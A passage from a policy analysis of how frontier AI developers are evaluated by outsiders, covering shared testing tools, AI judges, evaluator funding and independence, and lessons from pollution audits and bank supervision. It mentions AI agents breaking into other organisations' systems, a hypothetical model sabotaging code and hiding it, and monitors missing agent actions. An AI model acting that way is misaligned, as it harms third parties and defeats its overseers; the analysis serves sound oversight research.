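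### When everyone makes the same mistake

A shared tool can spread an error to everyone who uses it. Vivaria and Inspect were separate, so a difference between their results could have revealed a bug in one of them. Now that METR, Apollo and UK AISI all build on Inspect, a bug there could bias all their results in the same direction, and readers might mistake the agreement for independent confirmation.

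A team's private software may have just as many bugs as the Inspect framework itself, with far fewer people looking for them. More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect's code, and OpenUK's *Case study UK AI Safety Institute* (2024) points out that independent researchers and institutions can review it. When somebody fixes a bug in Inspect, every team that updates gets the fix.

Automatic judges are more worrying, because a judge can be consistently wrong without any visible error. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) had four automatic evaluators score the same 2,160 episodes of AI agents working on airline and retail tasks. An AI judge that scored the same episodes twice gave the same verdict 98.2 per cent of the time, but it agreed with the test's own scoring on only 48.8 to 68.3 per cent of episodes, depending on the type of task and the model. The disagreement doesn't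 show which of them was right. But a second organisation that reran the judge would get nearly identical verdicts and might wrongly conclude that it had confirmed them.

Checking judges against people is more informative. *AURA-Eval*, a test of whether agents act safely when they face risks, compared a panel of five AI judges with human reviewers. The panel's most common verdict matched the human one in 76.5 per cent of 226 samples, and in 97.7 per cent of those where all five judges agreed. Disagreement among judges is therefore a useful sign that a person should look at the case. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) similarly recommends using several judges and reporting their disagreements instead of averaging them. It also argues that evaluators should report how much a result depends on the choice of judge, which they rarely do.

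Some people also suspect judges of favouring models from their own developer. The June digest mentions a test of how well models avoid acting like clingy companions, in which a Claude model judged every answer and Claude models came top in four of nine categories. That could be favouritism, or Claude models could be better at this. *AURA-Eval* (2026) tested four models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for such a bias and detected none, with a largest shift of 2 percentage points. This is decent evidence against a large bias in that test, though judges might be more biased on subjective questions.

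Outsiders who use a developer's tool may also inherit its blind spots. Petri's first release counted whistleblowing as a misaligned behaviour, but reasonable people disagree about whether a model should report serious wrongdoing by its user. Anyone who runs Petri without changing its scoring has accepted Anthropic's answer. Anthropic has also had the chance to fix whatever Petri reveals in a Claude model before releasing it, so when an outsider runs the same scenarios and finds nothing, the result is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

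The auditor can also create problems, since it could put a model in a situation with no good way out. *Thumb on the scale* warns against steering a model towards a behaviour in a test and then reporting that the model chose it. It proposes showing beforehand that the model could have done something else, which would be a sensible check on Petri's scenarios.

The best reply to these concerns is that outsiders can adapt Petri. They can write their own scenarios, change the scoring and, in version 3, adjust the auditor separately from the model under test. But this takes time and skill, and people mostly adopt a ready-made tool to avoid needing as much of either. A government institute can probably rebuild the parts that matter, while a small team new to the field is more likely to run the scenarios that come with Petri.

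Public tests can also leak into training data. Evaluators sometimes plant a distinctive string of text in a test so they can later check whether a model was trained on it, but this doesn't stop a developer from training on the questions. ISED adds that a developer could use published questions to generate new training material in the same style. Evaluators who want to reduce the risk substantially therefore have to withhold a large share of the questions.

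Evaluators can publish the software for an Inspect test with a few sample questions, keep the other questions private, and compare a model's scores on the two sets. If the model does much better on the public questions, it may have trained on them. However, nobody else can rerun the private part of the test. ISED suggests that impartial bodies, such as the institutes in the network, could hold private questions and run the tests themselves.

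The scenarios that come with Petri are public too, so a developer could train a model to behave well in similar situations. Memorising old transcripts would help the model little, because the auditor improvises each conversation. Outsiders can avoid most of the risk of such training by writing new scenarios and keeping them from the developer.

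## Which arrangements last without commercial incentives?

Anyone with a copy of Inspect or Petri can keep using it, whatever happens to the people who wrote it. Secondments and reviews are more fragile because somebody has to pay the evaluators and a developer has to keep giving them access. Whether they can last without commercial incentives involves two questions: does the work continue when the developer pays the evaluator nothing, and does it continue when the developer doesn't expect it to bring in customers or investors? There is decent evidence on the first question, but the second is much harder to answer because a company that sells AI nearly always gains something by looking careful.

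### METR's unpaid assessments

METR doesn't accept compensation for assessing the risks of frontier AI systems. Its list of these assessments begins with the March 2023 pilots on GPT-4 and Claude. Including the three projects it published in October and November 2026, the total is 22 assessments in partnership with developers.

After the 2023 pilots, METR published no assessments for nearly 17 months, until one on OpenAI's GPT-4o in August 2024. Since then it has never gone as long as four months without publishing another. Of the 22 assessments, 21 concerned only Anthropic or OpenAI. Google and Meta also took part in the other, the Frontier Risk Report. Unpaid assessment has therefore continued for more than two years at Anthropic and OpenAI, and has happened once at Google and Meta.

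METR also lists three assessments of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen in which neither company took part. When a model's weights are public, outsiders can test it without an invitation, and the developer can't stop them later. This is the only form of assessment that needs no incentive for the developer, but evaluators can't see how the company works.

METR's partners give it access and free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, the correction that followed the 2023 pilots, already mentions companies providing computing credits. If a developer withdrew its credits, METR would have to pay for some of its other research or give it up.

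METR could buy credits for public models with enough donations, but it can't buy access to unreleased ones. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

### Who pays for METR

METR sought about $5 million for each of its three main workstreams in 2026, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). METR reported that by 14 August 2026 it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Donors may pay these commitments over several years. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* converts the figure to an annual rate of $142 million, but that assumes METR would raise the same amount again in the next six months.

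METR names many of its donors, including the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), people from the trading firm Jane Street, and foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences. Public bodies also fund METR. UK AISI is a donor, and a small part of METR's income comes from a contract to provide technical help to the European AI Office.

Critics argue that Anthropic's money reaches METR indirectly. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Kevin Bass, a newsletter writer, alleged in September that Anthropic shares owned by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, help fund the philanthropic organisations Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which in turn support METR.

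Protos repeated the claim without checking it. Moskovitz has said his Anthropic shares are all in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. The head of Coefficient Giving has said the shares did not go to his organisation. METR's list of named donors includes neither organisation, though the list is incomplete. Bass also thinks METR's reviews of Anthropic are suspiciously positive. The reviews mostly accepted Anthropic's conclusions, but METR found the evidence for one insufficient and disputed another.

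Bass has not shown that anyone influenced a review, but he could fairly point to a gap in METR's rules. METR's *Why donate?* rules out donations by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It doesn't mention investors, who may have far more money at stake than an ordinary employee. METR promises to disclose in its reports any conflict of interest it can't remove. It could also publish how much each large donor gives, so that readers could judge how much it depends on any one of them.

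Donations can also stop. Redwood Research worked with METR on both of the summer projects at OpenAI. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article about Redwood's finances, traces about $25 million of Redwood's past funding to one donor, Open Philanthropy, and warns that an organisation relying on a few large grants can lose most of its revenue from one year to the next. METR has more donors, but its finances have also changed a great deal in under a year, so far for the better.

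### Taxpayers and mixed incomes

Taxpayers fund government institutes, so these institutes don't depend on fees or donors. CAISI's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI survived a change of president and the renaming of the institute.

A government wants to know what these models could do to its citizens, so it has its own reason to keep funding a safety institute. But it can change its priorities after an election, or stop funding work that embarrasses companies it wants to attract. Government funding makes the institutes' salaries secure, but developers cooperate voluntarily, so the institutes' access to models is no more secure than METR's.

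Other evaluators combine several kinds of income. Epoch AI's *Support us* page asks for donations and lists paid and other work for outside organisations, including model evaluations for xAI in 2025 and a small pilot for Anthropic in 2024. Publishing this list lets readers check for conflicts of interest.

Goodfire and Apollo Research, two of OpenAI's embedded assessors, also sell products. Sales to other customers make a company less dependent on any one developer. But developers are natural customers for tools that inspect or monitor AI, so an assessor may be judging a company it hopes to sell to.

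### Anthropic pays Accenture

Anthropic has paid outsiders for safety work before. Tarantola reported in *Anthropic aims to fix one of the biggest problems in AI* that the company offered in July 2024 to pay third parties to build tests for advanced and dangerous AI abilities. But paying someone to write a test is much less sensitive than paying them to judge the company.

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will lead the work, which includes attacking models, assessing their alignment and testing safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of evaluation. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work.

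The $1 billion is money Accenture plans to invest, not a fee. Accenture is unlikely to invest that much for one client, so it presumably expects to sell evaluation to others. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* confirms that the deal isn't exclusive and that Accenture will do similar work for other developers.

The two companies already do a lot of business together. They have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

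This existing business is more worrying than the fee. Accenture is big enough to survive losing Anthropic's payments, but it helps other companies adopt AI and has built part of its own work around Claude. If Faculty found that Claude sometimes sabotages code and hides the sabotage, publishing the finding could alarm Accenture's clients and raise questions about code its own staff had written with Claude. Accenture would have a reason to play down the finding even if Anthropic had paid in full in advance.

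Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem, saying that funding should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". It says it is paying directly because the work is important and urgent. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. Neither company's statement addresses the joint business group, which would still exist even if someone else paid for the evaluation.

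### The Forum's conditions for independence

The AI Evaluator Forum has endorsed embedded assessments and set minimum conditions for their credibility, according to Charnock and colleagues. These are probably the conditions in the public letter that evaluators issued on the day of the Accenture announcement. As The Straits Times reports, the letter states that an evaluator should at least:

- not be owned or governed by a frontier AI company
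- have no other significant commercial business with one
- accept no payment or other reward that depends on its findings

The letter would allow a developer to pay an evaluator a fixed price, agreed beforehand, as long as they had no other significant business together. SecureBio sometimes asks companies to cover its costs, whatever the results, which fits these conditions. Accenture almost certainly fails the condition on other business because of its partnership with Anthropic.

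The conditions do less to guard against rewards that aren't written into a contract. An evaluator may hope for another engagement or fear losing access, a complaint Bak-Coleman made about the Forum's rules. As further safeguards, Brundage and colleagues propose mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms that stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, and an accreditation scheme. They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", with government-approved standards, that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The risk of losing accreditation would give auditors a reason to report honestly even when doing so might lose them work or access.

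### A pooled fund

A more thorough solution would stop developers from choosing and paying their own assessors. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that the companies pay into a common fund, which an independent nonprofit would run. It would work roughly like this:

1. Each company contributes a fixed share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, for instance 0.05 per cent. Philanthropists can add to the fund.
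2. The nonprofit sets the standards that assessors must meet, with advice from industry, academia and other nonprofits.
3. The fund chooses an assessor for each company and pays it.
4. After a set period, another assessor takes over.
5. Assessors can report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliate face sanctions.

Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could start the scheme by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund. They warn against repeating the case of Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions from consulting for the company and ignored signs of fraud. Their fund would remove the incentive to please a client, much as paying auditors centrally did in a trial in India.

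The proposed rate of 0.05 per cent would come to between $10 million and $50 million for companies that spend between $19 billion and $100 billion. That looked generous in July 2025, when most assessments were short tests from outside. Anthropic's planned investment alongside Accenture averages at least $200 million a year, and a company would need to spend $400 billion a year to contribute that much at the proposed rate. The comparison is rough because the investment is meant to build up a new field as well as pay for assessments, but continuous assessment by large teams would probably need a higher rate.

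The fund would also leave developers in control of access. Even if the fund chose a demanding assessor and paid it well, a developer could still refuse to let the assessor see the training data. Developers could stop contributing, too, unless a law or an agreement with penalties required them to continue. Because the assessors would share one funder, they could all lose their funding at once.

Koivula and Tlaie hope insurers will eventually supply some of the pressure by charging less to companies that undergo credible assessments. They borrow the idea from Germany, where more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers after a fatal explosion at a brewery in 1865. The association grew into the TÜV inspection system, so inspection that industry sets up can last a very long time. But boiler owners knew what an explosion would cost them, whereas Koivula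 and Tlaie acknowledge that AI risks may be global and hard to insure. They also acknowledge that insurance would need clear liability laws to work.

### The case for paying anyway

No pooled fund for embedded assessments existed when Anthropic hired Accenture, so the immediate choice was to pay somebody or rely on the few organisations that work unpaid. There are three main arguments for paying.

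A nonprofit's capacity depends on hiring as well as funding. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, has said METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. More donations therefore won't quickly produce many more evaluators. A large company already has staff, recruiters and offices near its clients, but it needs the same rare experts to lead the work and may outbid nonprofits for them. Accenture's plan to spend $1 billion on building capacity suggests it doesn't have enough of these people yet either.

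Speed is a weaker argument for paying evaluators than the announcement dates suggest. Anthropic announced its paid deal with Accenture six days after Amodei's essay, and announced METR's unpaid placement almost a month later. But METR was the first to get employee-like access. Its team was already at work when Anthropic announced the placement, while Anthropic's other partnerships were still at an early stage, as Reuters reported.

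The argument from professional liability is better in principle. A company under contract can promise to meet a professional standard and to pay damages if its work is negligent. An unpaid evaluator is less likely to accept that risk, and a serious claim could bankrupt a small nonprofit. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established good practice, with careless auditors remaining liable. It is unclear whether Accenture has accepted any liability to the public for its findings. If it is liable only to Anthropic, the threat of a lawsuit would make its work more careful but not more independent.

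Paid work therefore seems easiest to defend for well-defined jobs, such as repeating a known attack on every new version of a safeguard, where others can check the result. An overall verdict on a company's risks depends much more on judgement, and a paying client can influence it more easily.

### Why developers keep taking part

A developer that gets free expert help has a good reason to continue the arrangement even if customers never hear about it. METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring, for example, began with an interested employee rather than a marketing effort. This kind of work is probably the best candidate to last without commercial incentives, though better-protected products are also easier to sell.

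Reputation is a stronger motive for the public placements, and chief executives at other companies expressed general support for the idea. But Anthropic and OpenAI both had possible stock market listings ahead, so nobody can tell whether they would have hosted evaluators if they had not needed to impress investors. Google and Meta made no comparable pledge, and METR's list of published work includes no placement at either company.

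Reputation also works only if outsiders can tell good practice from bad. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), there was no independent way to distinguish developers with excellent safety practices from those with mediocre ones. METR's reluctance to compare companies in its Frontier Risk Report made it easier for careless companies to take part, but it also made it harder for careful ones to benefit.

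Incidents put pressure on developers to accept outside scrutiny for a while. OpenAI asked for outside investigators after its agents attacked Hugging Face. By October METR was also investigating Anthropic's disclosure that its models had broken into other organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide, and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had opened an inquiry into the industry. But cooperation that begins with a scandal could end when the scandal is forgotten. Incidents also bring lawsuits, and a company facing one may let its lawyers end the cooperation rather than have another frank report in its files.

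### Pledges and laws

Written commitments could make cooperation less dependent on goodwill, but most of them let the developer opt out. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, several companies promised to support outside testing. Charnock and colleagues quote company safety policies which say that Anthropic and Google DeepMind use external evaluations "as appropriate" and that OpenAI uses them "when available and feasible". A company could stop using outside evaluators altogether and still plausibly claim to have followed its policy.

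The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, though President Trump has called it "morally binding". The one-page text lists independent evaluation as one of four safety measures, but Reuters reports that it doesn't specify how the reviews should be done. A company could therefore satisfy it with terms like Anthropic's for METR or with much narrower ones.

The European Union's 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. Koivula and Tlaie note that the Code requires independent assessment only in specified situations. The requirement also covers only evaluations of models, so a developer could probably meet it by letting outsiders test a model before release, without showing them its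 monitoring or letting them speak to its staff.

Illinois has the firmest requirement of the three. Charnock and colleagues quote two parts of its law SB 315, passed in 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and judge whether their safeguards work. They must also hire a third party every year to independently audit whether they comply with that section of the law.

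The yearly audit matters because a developer can't skip it when an evaluator becomes inconvenient. It would keep outsiders coming back even without a scandal, a stock market listing or a friendly chief executive. But the auditor checks compliance with the law, which is narrower than checking whether the models are safe, so a company with a complete framework and weak safeguards might pass. The developer also hires the auditor, so auditors would have regular work but still depend on their client. Combining the Illinois audit requirement with a fund like Koivula and Tlaie's would address both problems.

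Brundage and colleagues suggest that public bodies require audits of the AI systems they buy, especially for health and defence, and require developers to carry explicit insurance for AI risks. This would give developers a commercial reason to accept scrutiny that depends on the audit taking place rather than on good publicity.

### What has lasted so far

Only METR's assessments of Anthropic and OpenAI, the government institutes' testing, and Inspect have lasted about two years or more. The first short secondment took place in 2026, and the longer placements began that autumn. The Accenture deal, the accord and the Illinois audits are too new for anyone to know whether they will survive a change of management, a fall in donations or a report that seriously damages a developer.

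Paired reviews have a slightly longer history. METR has conducted a series at Anthropic, and SecureBio published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic report before taking on the August chapter, according to Reuters. No other developer has yet had a comparable series.

| Channel | Who bears the cost | Have unpaid examples been repeated? | What could end them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondment | METR's donors pay its staff; the developer provides offices, equipment, credits and staff time. Anthropic pays Accenture | Yes, at Anthropic and OpenAI, but all since early 2026. Too short to show survival | The developer withdraws access; a leak of trade secrets; too few evaluators; a fall in donations |
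| Paired review | METR's donors pay for its reviews; the developer's staff supply evidence and answer questions | Yes, five times by METR at Anthropic since October 2025. The exercise with four developers has happened once | The developer stops sharing its reports; redactions make reviews uninformative; reviewers lose funding |
| Shared tools | Taxpayers pay for UK AISI's work on Inspect; Anthropic paid for Petri's early development, and its current funding is unclear | Yes. Inspect has had regular releases since May 2024; Petri reached its third version in 2026 | Maintainers lose funding or leave; tests become outdated. Users keep the code |

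## What evidence shows that these arrangements change safety practice?

An arrangement can last for years without making any model safer. A strong case that it works needs evidence of four linked steps: outsiders find a fault, the developer fixes it, the developer changes its practice so that similar faults stop appearing, and failures then become rarer or less damaging. Suppose an evaluator discovers that a monitor misses anything an AI agent does through one programming tool. The table shows what would establish each step in this case, and how much is publicly known about each step at frontier developers.

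| Link | What would show it | Public evidence from AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | A dated report that describes the gap | Many cases, often redacted |
| Fix | A second test in which the monitor catches the same behaviour | Several fixes, a few with retests |
| Lasting change | Later tests, on new monitors, that find no similar gap | Suggestive at best |
| Fewer or smaller failures | Less harm than there would have been without the outsiders | None |

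Developers have recorded fixes and adopted recommendations, so the first two links are reasonably well supported. The other two are much harder to establish from cases that the participants chose and described themselves. Neither a developer nor an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has much reason to announce that a three-week visit produced nothing useful, so readers mostly hear about successes and can't tell how many failures there were.

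The cases also lack a comparison. The developer might have made the change anyway, so before crediting outsiders with it, one would want to see a similar company, or a similar system in the same company, where no outsiders were involved.

Even a real improvement may not last long enough to study. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They want every finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to expire automatically when those conditions change.

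Counting incidents wouldn't be enough to show whether these arrangements change safety practice. Serious incidents are rare, and the public mostly learns about them from the companies. A developer with external evaluators in its offices might also report more incidents than one without, simply because the evaluators help detect them.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on what they publicly disclosed about keeping promises made in 2023. The average score was 53 per cent. But a company can score well by disclosing more, and the study wasn't designed to test whether outside evaluators improved developers' safety practice.

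No published study appears to compare safety at developers that host evaluators with safety at those that don't, or to follow one set of recommendations through several generations of models. The first comparison would be hard to interpret because Anthropic and OpenAI volunteered to host evaluators, and companies that volunteer may already differ from those that don't.

Researchers have proposed ways to fill these gaps. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to stay involved long enough to test whether corrective measures remain effective. Brundage and colleagues want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public analysis of how good the audits are. Until such work exists, the best measurements come from other industries.

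### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily must hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the pollution from the factory's pipes and chimneys, and reports to the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, much as Anthropic does with Accenture.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system together with the regulator. They took 473 factories in two industrial regions and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for two years:

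1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of taking proper measurements.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

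The remaining factories kept hiring and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the trial the engineers made surprise visits to some of these factories too, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements under both systems.

Audit reports under the old system were largely false. For fine particles in chimney smoke, auditors reported that 93 per cent of factories met the legal limit, while 59 per cent of the engineers' readings exceeded it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Many auditors had presumably skipped the measurements, since factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper one at a textile factory, the most common type in the trial, cost roughly 40,000.

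Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the factories where the new rules applied, so it is unlikely that the trial had just attracted more honest auditors.

The new rules also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under those rules. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the trial, about a tenth of the factories had their water or electricity cut off at least once as a penalty.

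This is much stronger evidence than anything available for AI, since it links better reporting to less pollution and has a proper comparison group. Water pollution fell, but the changes in air pollution and in the share of readings that met the legal limit were too small to distinguish from chance. A few factories with extreme readings also account for part of the average effect. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

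The trial also can't show which of the four rules caused the change, because every factory in the treated half got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but no treated factory went without the bonus that year for comparison.

The researchers argue that the rules depend on each other. A factory can still make side payments to a well-paid auditor if nobody checks the readings, and checks do less good if auditors can win more work by being lenient. The Gujarat results therefore support the rules together better than they support central payment alone. Koivula and Tlaie's proposed fund for AI assessments has no obvious equivalent of the surprise visits.

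### The year the supervisors quit

A trial that deliberately removed supervision from banks would be hard to justify, but an office move in the United States came close to such a trial.

In 1983 the body that supervised savings and loan associations in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas. These associations, also called thrifts, mostly financed homes. Of the 48 people in the supervision division, 37 resigned instead of moving. Most of the others were clerical staff, which left two field agents to supervise nearly 500 thrifts. Kandrac and Schlusche (2017), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, compared what happened next with what happened in other districts, where thrifts were under the same federal rules but kept their supervisors.

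This is a good comparison because the move had nothing to do with how risky the thrifts were. The region's officials wanted better transport links. Unlike AI companies that invite evaluators, the thrifts didn't choose the change in their oversight. Before the move, risky lending had followed similar trends inside and outside the district.

Afterwards, thrifts in the district raised the share of their total assets held in risky property investments by about 3.5 to 5 percentage points more than thrifts elsewhere did. This was a large change, since the share had been about 7.5 per cent when the study began. By the end of 1985 the estimated gap had passed 7 points. Early in 1986 other districts promised 250 staff for six weeks of intensive examinations, and the gap stopped growing when the staff arrived.

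The oil boom and bust in Texas and Louisiana during these years could also explain the rise in risky lending. But Kandrac and Schlusche found a similar effect when they compared Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, two states that produced little oil. Commercial banks in the same district, which faced the same local economy but had different supervisors, showed no comparable rise in risky lending.

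When thrifts in the district later failed, the cost as a share of their assets was about 30 percentage points higher than for failures elsewhere, after allowing for other differences. This result is weaker than the one on lending because too few thrifts failed before 1983 to show whether failures in the district had always cost more. Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left* reports the researchers' estimate that there were about 24 extra failures in total, costing about $5.4 billion. The published version of the study, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021), also reports that the district's thrifts grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital.

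So routine oversight affected behaviour even though no rule had changed. But the circumstances were extreme. Thrifts had just gained new powers to make risky loans, many had almost no capital left to lose, and they lost nearly all of their supervisors at once. The study is much weaker evidence of what a company gains from a sixth evaluator.

Banking offers some evidence on the effects of adding supervision where it already exists. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) compared similar American banks, some of which received more attention from supervisors because they were among the largest in their region. The banks that received more attention held less risky loans and had steadier results, without lower growth or profits. This is encouraging for AI developers who fear that scrutiny will slow them down. However, closer supervision has drawbacks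 in some circumstances. *Supervision Matters* (2026), a conference summary from Columbia SIPA, notes that early intervention in troubled banks reduces the cost of failures but also tightens credit.

### Examiners who grow close to the bank

The conference summary also supports putting evaluators on site. Examiners' ratings contain information that isn't in public data, and are more informative when examiners visit the bank and work close to it. Kandrac and Schlusche cite Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, who used the opening and closing of supervisors' field offices to study distance and found that banks further from their supervisors borrowed more and were more likely to fail.

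Closeness can also make examiners reluctant to act on what they know. Before the 2008 financial crisis, some of the New York Fed's supervisors had offices inside major banks. A study of the Fed's failings, which the Fed commissioned in 2009, found that these supervisors did not act on things they saw, according to CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014). The supervisors said it was demoralising when banks complained about intrusion and senior managers didn't back them. Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump* adds that examiners relied on good relations with bankers and often thought that avoiding confrontation helped them do their jobs. The study called the result "excessive deference".

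METR's admission that its need for good relations influenced its Frontier Risk Report sounds quite similar to the New York Fed's findings. Those findings came from interviews and are credible because staff were criticising their own employer, but nobody measured whether banks with more deferential examiners took more risk.

Evidence from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another American bank supervisor, is also mixed. American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* reports that the GAO, the government's audit office, warned in 2024 that case managers who stay with one bank for a long time may grow close to its management. Examiners described behaviour they considered biased, including informal meetings that may have been inappropriate. Case managers don't always work on site, so the risk seems to come from years of contact as well as from a shared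 office. In response to GAO concerns about examiners who leave for jobs at banks, the FDIC said that neither organisation had found evidence of capture in a four-year review, according to FinTech Futures' *GAO urges FDIC to stop examiners fishing for bank jobs*. That is only somewhat reassuring, because examiners may soften a judgement without leaving evidence.

Rotation has better evidence behind it. In *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008) studied loan officers at a bank that regularly reassigned them to different borrowers. When officers expected to be replaced soon, their reports became more accurate and contained more bad news. Officers look a little careless when they report a problem themselves, but much worse when a successor discovers it. The officers were bank employees, so their incentives differed from an outside evaluator's. Still,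 it would be easy to tell an embedded team from the start that another team will eventually review the same records.

Rotation also shows how much an assessment can depend on who makes it. Federal and state supervisors take turns examining some American banks, on a schedule fixed by law. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used that schedule to compare how the two judged the same banks, and found that federal supervisors downgraded them almost twice as often. This gap doesn't show which supervisors were right, but because the rules were identical, the paper attributes it to differences in the regulators' institutional design and incentives.

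Ratings also depend on who does the examining. *Noisy Experts?* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024) found that the examiner's identity partly predicts a bank's rating, even after accounting for the bank's condition. METR has written every published review in the series on Anthropic's risk reports, so readers can't separate Anthropic's level of risk from METR's habits of judgement. To separate them, a second organisation would have to review the same report independently.

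### Nuclear plants and hospitals

The closest match for two-way secondment is in American nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams to evaluate every plant. Plants lend experienced staff to these teams, so an engineer may spend a couple of weeks finding faults at another company's reactor and then bring its best ideas back to their own plant. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how this worked and credits INPO with much of the industry's improvement. Operators had a strong reason to care about each other's safety, because another serious accident at any plant would have threatened them all.

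Emergency shutdowns became much rarer in the years that followed. This is a measured outcome, but INPO's contribution to it is unclear. Every operator joined, which left no comparison group, and the federal regulator tightened its own requirements after the same accident. INPO also keeps its evaluations of individual plants confidential, so outsiders can't check whether plants with worse reviews improved more.

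Peer evaluation can also miss a serious fault. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid in one place. The corrosion had been developing for years, and neither the industry's evaluators nor federal inspectors had stopped it.

Frontier developers would find it harder to lend each other staff than electricity companies did. American electricity companies mostly served separate regions when they set up INPO, so an engineer who shared a better procedure gave away little competitive advantage. Anthropic and OpenAI compete for the same customers. However, an accident at one company could bring strict rules for everyone, and that may be reason enough to exchange methods for containing agents. These methods reveal less than training methods do.

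Health services often use secondments, but studies of them rarely measure results for patients. Gerrish and Piercy (2014), in *Capacity Development for Knowledge Translation*, evaluated secondments in England that were meant to help clinical staff put research into practice. They relied on reports from the secondees and the people around them, mainly about skills and how well the arrangement had worked. Such reports are useful for designing secondments, since participants know whether they had enough time or a clear role, but they can't show that patients did better. An AI researcher's report of having learned a lot on a placement is the same type of evidence.

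### What carries over to AI

The most transferable result is that the same reviewers report differently when their incentives change. The Gujarat auditors reported more accurately without better instruments or stronger characters, and loan officers became franker because they expected a successor. Both results depend on how people behave when someone else controls their income or reputation, and that behaviour is unlikely to be very different in an AI company.

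It is less certain that better reports would change what developers do. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a factory's electricity, and bank supervisors can order a bank to act. METR can publish its findings, but it can't make Anthropic fix anything. An evaluator's report may therefore have less effect on a developer than an honest audit had on a factory, unless customers, investors or governments respond to it.

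Some of the evidence used to measure these effects also has no counterpart in AI. An engineer can repeat a chimney reading two weeks later and get a similar answer if the factory hasn't changed. Bank failures have a cost in dollars. Researchers have no agreed unit for the risk that a model will sabotage its developer's work, and they can't check whether the catastrophes evaluators most want to prevent have become rarer, because none has happened. They have to use substitutes, such as how long testers take to break a safeguard or how often a monitor catches planted misbehaviour. Developers could improve those numbers without reducing the danger much.

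There are also too few frontier developers for a trial like the one in Gujarat. With four companies, any difference between two that host evaluators and two that don't could easily have another cause. A trial inside one company would be more practical. If a developer had 40 monitoring systems for its agents, evaluators could review 20 of them, chosen by lottery, and leave the others until the following quarter. Before the second round, someone who didn't know which systems had been reviewed could test all 40 with the same planted misbehaviour.

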